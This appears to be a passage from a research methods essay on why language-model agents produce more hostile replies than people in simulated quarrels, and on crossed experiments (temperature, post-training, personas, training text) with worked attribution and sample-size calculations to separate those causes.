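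ChatGPT probably didn't become ruder during the parking disputes through this kind of compounding, because it was answering real people who were themselves getting ruder. But if the researchers collected all its replies in one continuous chat, its own earlier insults were still in the context and may have influenced its later replies. The escalating exchange printed in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* consists entirely of ChatGPT's lines, which read as if they were answering one another. Starting a new chat for every turn would have ruled out this influence.

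The best evidence against compounding comes from conversations between two models. In *I Want to Break Free!* (2024), Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues had one model play a prison guard and another a prisoner who wanted either more time in the yard or to escape. The guard wrote ten messages and the prisoner nine. In conversations with a lot of toxicity, the level usually held steady or peaked early and then declined. It rose throughout in only a minority of scenarios. One side's toxicity also rarely helped predict the other's next message, though with so few messages per conversation the test could easily have missed a real effect.

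The guard's persona mattered much more. An abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages by 25 percentage points compared with a guard given no personality, and a respectful guard lowered it by 12. Some toxicity appeared even when neither side had a personality, so the roles alone could produce it. These results fit the idea of a standing instruction, since a model that is abusive from its first message has little room to escalate. They come from three models released in 2023 and 2024, after the researchers excluded two others that kept mixing up the roles.

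In the jersey dispute, models argued with copies of themselves, but the published anger scores are averages over whole dialogues, so they can't show whether anger grew from one turn to the next.

### A social network without people

If models make one another more hostile, the effect might be clearest where they have interacted for months. Chirper.ai is a social network whose users are all language models with a memory of their past activity. Most start with a persona, called a "backstory". *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts that 32,000 of these users made between April 2023 and May 2024.

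They found that 31% of the accounts had posted something toxic at least once, meaning a post with a Perspective score above 0.5. This is not evidence that models are more hostile than people. The accounts wrote about 220 posts each on average, and if every account had written that many, a 0.17% chance of toxicity per post would be enough for 31% of them to post something toxic. On Reddit, about a third of active accounts had passed 0.5 on a stricter scale for *severe* toxicity.

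Over time, the accounts' posts became less like their backstories, and the similarity between accounts that followed one another rose about sixfold in a year. Similarity also rose among the 4,805 accounts without a backstory, so personas can't be the whole explanation. The models may have been influencing one another, but the whole network may also have drifted towards the same topics. Hashemi and Macy call their study descriptive rather than causal. They also measured how similar the posts were, and posts can become more similar without becoming more hostile.

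Two other results suggest that any spread of hostility between accounts was limited. Toxic accounts tended to follow one another, but only about half as strongly as in the human networks used for comparison. A classifier given only an account's backstory could also predict whether the account's posts favoured or opposed humans, a popular subject on the site, with a score of 80 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. Adding the posts and opinions of connected accounts raised the score only to 83.

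### Testing the persona

The simplest test of a persona is to remove one statement at a time and measure the change in the share of hostile replies. That change has to be compared with human data, because even a perfect imitator should become calmer when the prompt no longer mentions a short temper. Suppose that people who call themselves short-tempered are hostile in 30% of their replies, and other people in 20%. If removing "You are short-tempered" lowers the model's share from 60% to 20%, the effect is 40 points in the model but only 10 in people, so the model exaggerates the difference by 30 points.

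Removing statements one at a time can miss an effect if several of them do the same job. For example, a persona might include both "You are short-tempered" and "You never back down", and the model might be hostile in 60% of its replies with either statement or both, but in 20% with neither. Removing just one would leave the rate at 60%, so neither would appear to contribute to the hostility. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the attribute that most influenced an answer, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

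A fairer method is to start from an empty persona, add the statements in every possible order, and average what each one contributes. In this example, each statement adds 40 points when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its average contribution, known as its Shapley value, is 20 points. With three statements, the researcher needs eight versions of the persona, but with 15 she would need 32,768. For long personas, she can group similar statements or try a random sample of orders.

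She should delete a statement rather than negate it. Michailidis and colleagues warn that even "You never talk about politics" can bring the subject up, and "You never insult people" might do the same for insults. She can also try a weaker wording, such as "You lose your temper in about one argument out of ten", but GPT-4o failed to follow a stated 70/30 split, so some models may ignore the number. Michailidis and colleagues also cite a study in which presenting personas as prose or as a bullet list changed simulated people's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points.

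A researcher who trims a persona until its replies match the human baseline may end up with a version that matches by luck, so she has to check the final version on quarrels she didn't use for the trimming. She should also publish the full prompt and the rules she used to turn survey answers into statements.

### Testing the examples and the earlier turns

To test the effect of the examples, the researcher keeps the number of past messages at 30 and varies how many are hostile, say 0, 1, 3 and 10. If the model treats them as a sample, its own hostility should rise roughly in line with the number of hostile messages. A large jump after the first hostile message, with little change after that, would mean that the model responds to whether there are insults and not to how many there are. She also shuffles the messages into several random orders, in case the last few have more influence than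 the rest. Finally, she swaps the sets of messages between users while keeping the provocations the same, and if the excess hostility moves with the messages, they are the cause.

The turn-swap test starts from a quarrel in which the model has played both sides. The researcher keeps the latest provocation, replaces the model's earlier turns with human ones, and compares the model's replies with and without the swap. She does this with two sets of human turns, one from real quarrels about the same subject and one that raters find as hostile as the model's own turns. If the model becomes milder after the first set but not the second, its earlier turns mattered because they were too hostile, as compounding predicts. If it becomes milder after both, something else about its own writing keeps it hostile.

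*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar paired design in a discussion between several models. The first model to respond is either neutral or toxic, and everything else stays the same. The effect is

average toxicity of the other models' messages after a toxic start − the same average after a neutral start

The first model's own messages don't count. Otherwise the toxic version would score higher even if nobody reacted to it.

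### Asking for a reply in the model's own voice

The last test shows the model the same quarrel and changes only the request, asking how the model itself would answer instead of what this driver would say. If the exaggeration appears only when the model speaks as the driver, then playing a character is part of the cause. A mild reply in the model's own voice doesn't rule out the training text as a cause, however, because post-training may suppress the exaggeration in the Assistant but not in other roles.

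Human volunteers need to be given the same two requests as the model. Suchecki and Florès argue that a model with a persona behaves less like a respondent than like a judge guessing from a few clues what such a person would probably say. Human judges might exaggerate too. If volunteers read "You are a short-tempered driver" and write replies as hostile as the model's, the description is enough to produce the caricature, and the model exaggerates no more than people playing the same part.

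## How to separate the explanations in one experiment

The effects of decoding, post-training, training text and prompts depend on one another, so testing them one at a time could misjudge all four. For example, when Ziaei raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in one of the survey-trained models, only 3.7% of its answers changed. The same increase might have a much larger effect on a base model, whose range post-training hasn't narrowed, so testing only the survey-trained model could make temperature seem less important than it is.

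One cause can also hide another, as when preference training made the models trained on 4chan the least toxic of all. Or one cause can be necessary for another to have an effect. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, the Gemini models exceeded the human level only when the prompt included a user's tweets, so there would have been no excess to explain in a temperature test without them.

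*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured an interaction of this kind directly. Copies of each model from seven open model families played games against one another, such as deciding whether to pay into a shared pool, and could see either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. The longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after training on examples, and 11 points after later preference or reward training. Testing only the base models would have suggested that history makes almost no difference. Refusing to cooperate isn't the same as hostility, but an experiment on hostility can use the same method of varying two factors together and checking whether the effect of one depends on the other.

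### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen to a model's excess hostility if only one cause is at work.

| Cause of the excess | Temperature falls | Post-training is removed | Human baseline changes from face to face to online | Persona and examples are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Grows | Remains at low temperatures | Shrinks but remains at low temperatures | Little change |
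| Post-training | Little change | Disappears | Shrinks but remains | Little change, unless training rewarded staying in character |
| Training text | Little change | Remains, and may grow | Disappears | Little change |
| Prompt | Little change | Remains, unless only tuned models overplay a role | Shrinks but remains | Disappears |

The human baseline column is the easiest to misread. If people are hostile in 10% of their replies face to face and 15% online, switching to the online baseline cuts the model's excess hostility by 5 percentage points, whatever caused it. A smaller excess therefore isn't in itself a sign that hostile training text is the cause.

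Four separate tests would find the cause of the exaggeration if there were only one. If there are two or more, each test gives only a partial result, and these results may not add up to the full amount of exaggeration.

### The crossed design

The smallest experiment that can detect an interaction between decoding and post-training has four conditions: a base model and its tuned version, each run at a temperature of 1 and at a low temperature. The low temperature should be the one at which the excess first appeared. The example below uses 0, where decoding can have its largest effect.

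The researcher collects about 680 real quarrels that took place after the models' training ended. She cuts each one off just after a provocation and keeps the reply that a person gave. In each of the four conditions, a model gets the same plain script, without a persona or examples, and writes one reply per quarrel with truncation off.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, came close to this design. They had seven base models and their tuned versions continue the same real conversations, including 1,024 from Reddit, eight times each. The base models gave people's words about the same probability as their own, while the tuned models gave people's words much less probability than their own. But only the tuned models got an instruction to simulate a user, so the difference mixes the effects of training and prompting.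 This experiment should therefore give both models the same script.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also compares human, base-model and tuned-model continuations of the same opening, all of the same length. Length matters for hostility too, since a longer reply has more room for an insult.

Including the human replies, there are 3,400 to rate. Three raters for each makes 10,200 ratings, or about 85 hours at 30 seconds each. No rater should judge two replies to the same quarrel, because comparing them would make it easier to guess which one a person wrote. This rule requires at least 15 raters.

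If the excess appeared with a persona or sample messages in the prompt, she has to run the four conditions both with and without them. That makes eight conditions and 5,440 model replies. She needs a separate laboratory study for face-to-face replies.

### Dividing the excess among the causes

Suppose that people are hostile in 10% of their replies and the models give these results.

| Model | Hostile replies at a temperature of 1 | Hostile replies at a low temperature |
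|---|---|---|
| Base | 12% | 16% |
| Tuned | 15% | 25% |

The tuned model at a low temperature exceeds people by 15 points. The base model at a temperature of 1 exceeds them by 2, which leaves 13 points to divide between decoding and post-training. The split depends on which of the two the researcher changes first.

If she lowers the temperature first, hostility rises from 12% to 16%, so decoding accounts for 4 points. Post-training then takes it from 16% to 25% and accounts for 9. If she starts with post-training, it accounts for only 3 points (12% to 15%), and decoding accounts for 10 (15% to 25%). Neither order is more correct than the other, so she averages them, as with the statements in a persona:

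decoding = (4 + 10) ÷ 2 = 7 points

post-training = (9 + 3) ÷ 2 = 6 points

She should report both orders along with the averages. The averages alone would mislead anyone who wanted to fix the model, because raising the tuned model's temperature to 1 would remove 10 points of hostility, not the average of 7. Michailidis and colleagues give similar advice for personas, recommending that researchers report the effect of each component alone and the cumulative effect of the components.

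Lowering the temperature raises the share of hostile replies by 6 points more in the tuned model than in the base model. Part of this difference may arise because the tuned model starts with a higher share, and the same change in odds can shift a higher share by more points. But lowering the temperature multiplies the odds of a hostile reply by 1.4 in the base model and 1.9 in the tuned model, so the interaction remains when measured in odds.

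Post-training could produce exactly these numbers by concentrating the hostility in fewer quarrels. For example, the tuned model might be hostile 60% of the time in a quarter of the quarrels and never in the rest, which averages 15%. At a temperature of 0 it always gives the most likely reply, so it would be hostile every time in that quarter, or 25% overall. The base model might be hostile 60% of the time in 16% of the quarrels and about 3% of the time in the rest, which averages 12% and rises to 16% at a temperature of 0. The researcher can check this by drawing 50 replies to each of a few dozen quarrels at a temperature of 1 and seeing how the hostile replies are spread across the quarrels.

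### Why the remaining 2 points don't prove a data effect

The remaining 2 points can't be attributed to hostile training text from this experiment alone, because the training text was never varied. Neither post-training nor a low temperature can have caused them, but they could have several sources other than hostile text.

Differences between the model's replies and people's could be chance. They could also reflect the choice of people, since a base model that matched the average online comment would score higher than a calmer group. The script's layout could affect the replies too, because the script is part of the prompt and may look more like a screenplay than a forum thread. Base models also learn imperfectly, so raters may mistake some garbled replies for rude ones. Finally, opposite errors could partly cancel out. For example, the training text might add 6 points while the model's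 failure to follow the argument removes 4.

Evidence for a data effect has to come from counting how often insults in the corpus get hostile replies, or from training small models on different data mixtures.

### How many quarrels the experiment needs

To compare two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent exchanges needed in each condition is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

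The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For 10% against 15%,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

The other comparisons in the example need very different numbers.

| Comparison | Exchanges needed per condition |
|---|---|
| People (10%) and the tuned model at a low temperature (25%) | about 100 |
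| People (10%) and the tuned model at a temperature of 1 (15%) | about 680 |
| Effect of temperature on the base model (4 points) and on the tuned model (10 points) | about 1,210 |
| People (10%) and the base model at a temperature of 1 (12%) | about 3,830 |

With 680 exchanges per condition, the experiment would easily detect the overall excess but would provide little evidence about the base model, whose 2 points have a 95% interval from about −1 to 5. The averages for decoding and post-training, 7 and 6 points, would each have a margin of error of about 3 points, so they are too close to rank.

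These figures treat the conditions as separate samples. Every condition uses the same quarrels, so a paired analysis may need fewer of them. If hostility in two conditions correlates at 0.3 across quarrels, about 480 quarrels are enough to tell 10% from 15%. The researcher won't know the correlation in advance, so planning for 680 is safer.

Taking several turns from each quarrel doesn't give the same information as taking one turn from several quarrels, because an angry turn tends to follow another. In the simulated threads of *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), the toxicity of a comment and of the reply to it had a correlation of 0.39. If any two of the *m* turns taken from a quarrel have a correlation of ρ, the required number of turns grows by a factor of

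1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With five turns per quarrel and a correlation of 0.4, the factor is 2.6, so she would need about 1,770 turns from 355 quarrels instead of 680 turns from 680 quarrels. Turns further apart are probably less alike, so the true factor may be smaller. Using five turns per quarrel makes sense if quarrels are hard to find, but not if rating is the main expense.

Repeating the same quarrel at a low temperature helps even less. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports no significance tests because its runs barely differed at a temperature of 0.3, so more runs could have made any difference significant. To avoid confidence intervals that are too narrow, the researcher can resample whole quarrels, with all their turns and replies, instead of single replies. Ziaei did the equivalent with survey answers, resampling 71 combinations of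 country and question rather than the 10,000 individual predictions.

Testing more quarrels also can't show whether the result holds for other models. In the cooperation games, the example-trained models lost an average of 6.9 points more than their base models when given the longer history, but the seven families varied so much that the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 13.7. To support a claim about language models in general, adding a second and third family would help more than adding another thousand quarrels.

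### Which open models allow the experiment

The crossed design needs only a base model and its tuned version, which many developers publish. Tracing an excess to a particular stage of post-training, or to the training text, requires much more material, which several model families offer as of late 2026.

| Family | Stages released, in order of training | Is the base model's training text public? |
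|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters) and Olmo 3.1 (32 billion) | Base, examples, preferences, rewards | Yes |
| Olmo 2 (1 to 32 billion) | Base, examples, preferences, rewards | Yes |
| Apertus 1.5 (8 and 70 billion) | Base, examples, rewards, preferences | Yes |
| Instella-MoE | Base, examples, preferences, rewards | Data mixtures released |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion) | Examples, preferences, rewards, on top of Meta's Llama 3.1 | No |
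| Olmicro (0.3 to 2.7 billion) | Base only | Yes |

Olmo 3 is the natural first choice, because Karouzos and colleagues have already measured how much variety its checkpoints lose at each stage. They ran all 13 at the same temperature, so the interaction with decoding is still unmeasured. According to *Olmo 3*, from the non-profit research institute Ai2, the release covers the whole development process and lets users trace a model back to its training data. *SwaFlow* (2026), which uses the same pretraining corpus for another kind of language model, adds that the corpus's licence lets anyone redistribute it with attribution, so a researcher could publish the quarrels she finds in it. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the exact names of the Olmo 2, Olmo 3, Olmo 3.1 and Tülu 3 checkpoints, which don't follow one pattern.

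Apertus 1.5 would make a good second model family because its release includes a separate download for each training stage, the training data, and the preference pairs (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026). Its developers applied reward training before preference training, the reverse of Olmo's order. If hostility rose at the preference stage in both families, the order of the stages would be unlikely to explain the rise. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similarly complete release.

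Olmicro can't be used for the crossed design because it has no tuned versions, but it suits experiments on the training text. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 30, 2026, pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, and pretraining the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines. The release includes 1,707 checkpoints from partway through training, so a researcher could see when hostile replies to insults begin to appear.

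If post-training is the cause, the researcher can look for the training examples responsible. Ai2 describes how the company Goodfire used Olmo's open post-training tools to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test targeted fixes.

### What closed models can still show

With a closed model, a researcher can add or remove the persona and examples, compare the replies with those of different groups of people, and sometimes change the temperature, but she can't remove the post-training or search the training text.

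In the invented example, she would see only the tuned model's 15% and 25%. She could attribute 10 of the 15 excess points to the low temperature's effect on a model that was already post-trained. The other 5 could come from post-training, the training text, the script or any combination of them. If the company also fixed the temperature, she would see only the total excess.

Results from open models may not apply to closed ones. *Not X, but When* (2026) studies Chinese-language models' overuse of a "not this but that" construction. Given the same prompts, the closed models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, while ten of the twelve open checkpoints used it less than 0.5 times. The rate in human writing was 0.9. A researcher who had studied only the open models would have found hardly any overuse to explain. Before she applies an explanation from Olmo to a closed model,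 she should check that both show a similar excess on the same quarrels, and that the changes she can make in both affect the excess in the same way.

### Results that would remain ambiguous

Suppose that the base model at both temperatures and the tuned model at a temperature of 1 all match people at 10%, while the tuned model at a low temperature reaches 25%. Averaging over the orders in which the two changes can be made attributes 7.5 points each to decoding and post-training, although neither adds anything without the other. The excess requires both, so removing either would eliminate it.

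Percentages of the excess are hard to interpret when effects run in opposite directions, so the researcher should report percentage points instead. Suppose people are hostile in 10% of their replies. The base model is hostile in 20% at a temperature of 1 and 25% at a low temperature, while the tuned model is hostile in 10% and 15%. At the low temperature, the tuned model exceeds people by 5 points. The base model started with an excess of 10 points, decoding added 5, and post-training removed 10. As percentages of the final excess, these would be 200%, 100% and −200%.

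If all four conditions exceed people by the same amount, decoding and post-training are unlikely causes, but the training text, the script and an unsuitable human baseline all remain possible. If comparing the models with people online removes the excess, that would favour the training text. But the excess would also disappear if the script caused it and the online group happened to be hostile enough to match it. Rewriting the script as a forum thread would help to tell these two explanations apart, since it would change only the layout and not the wording of the quarrel.

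Finally, the results may differ between two model families, with decoding responsible for the excess hostility in one and post-training in the other. This could reflect a real difference between the developers' methods or just noise in two small experiments. Repeating each experiment on new quarrels would show which. If the difference held up, the cause would have to be established separately for each model.
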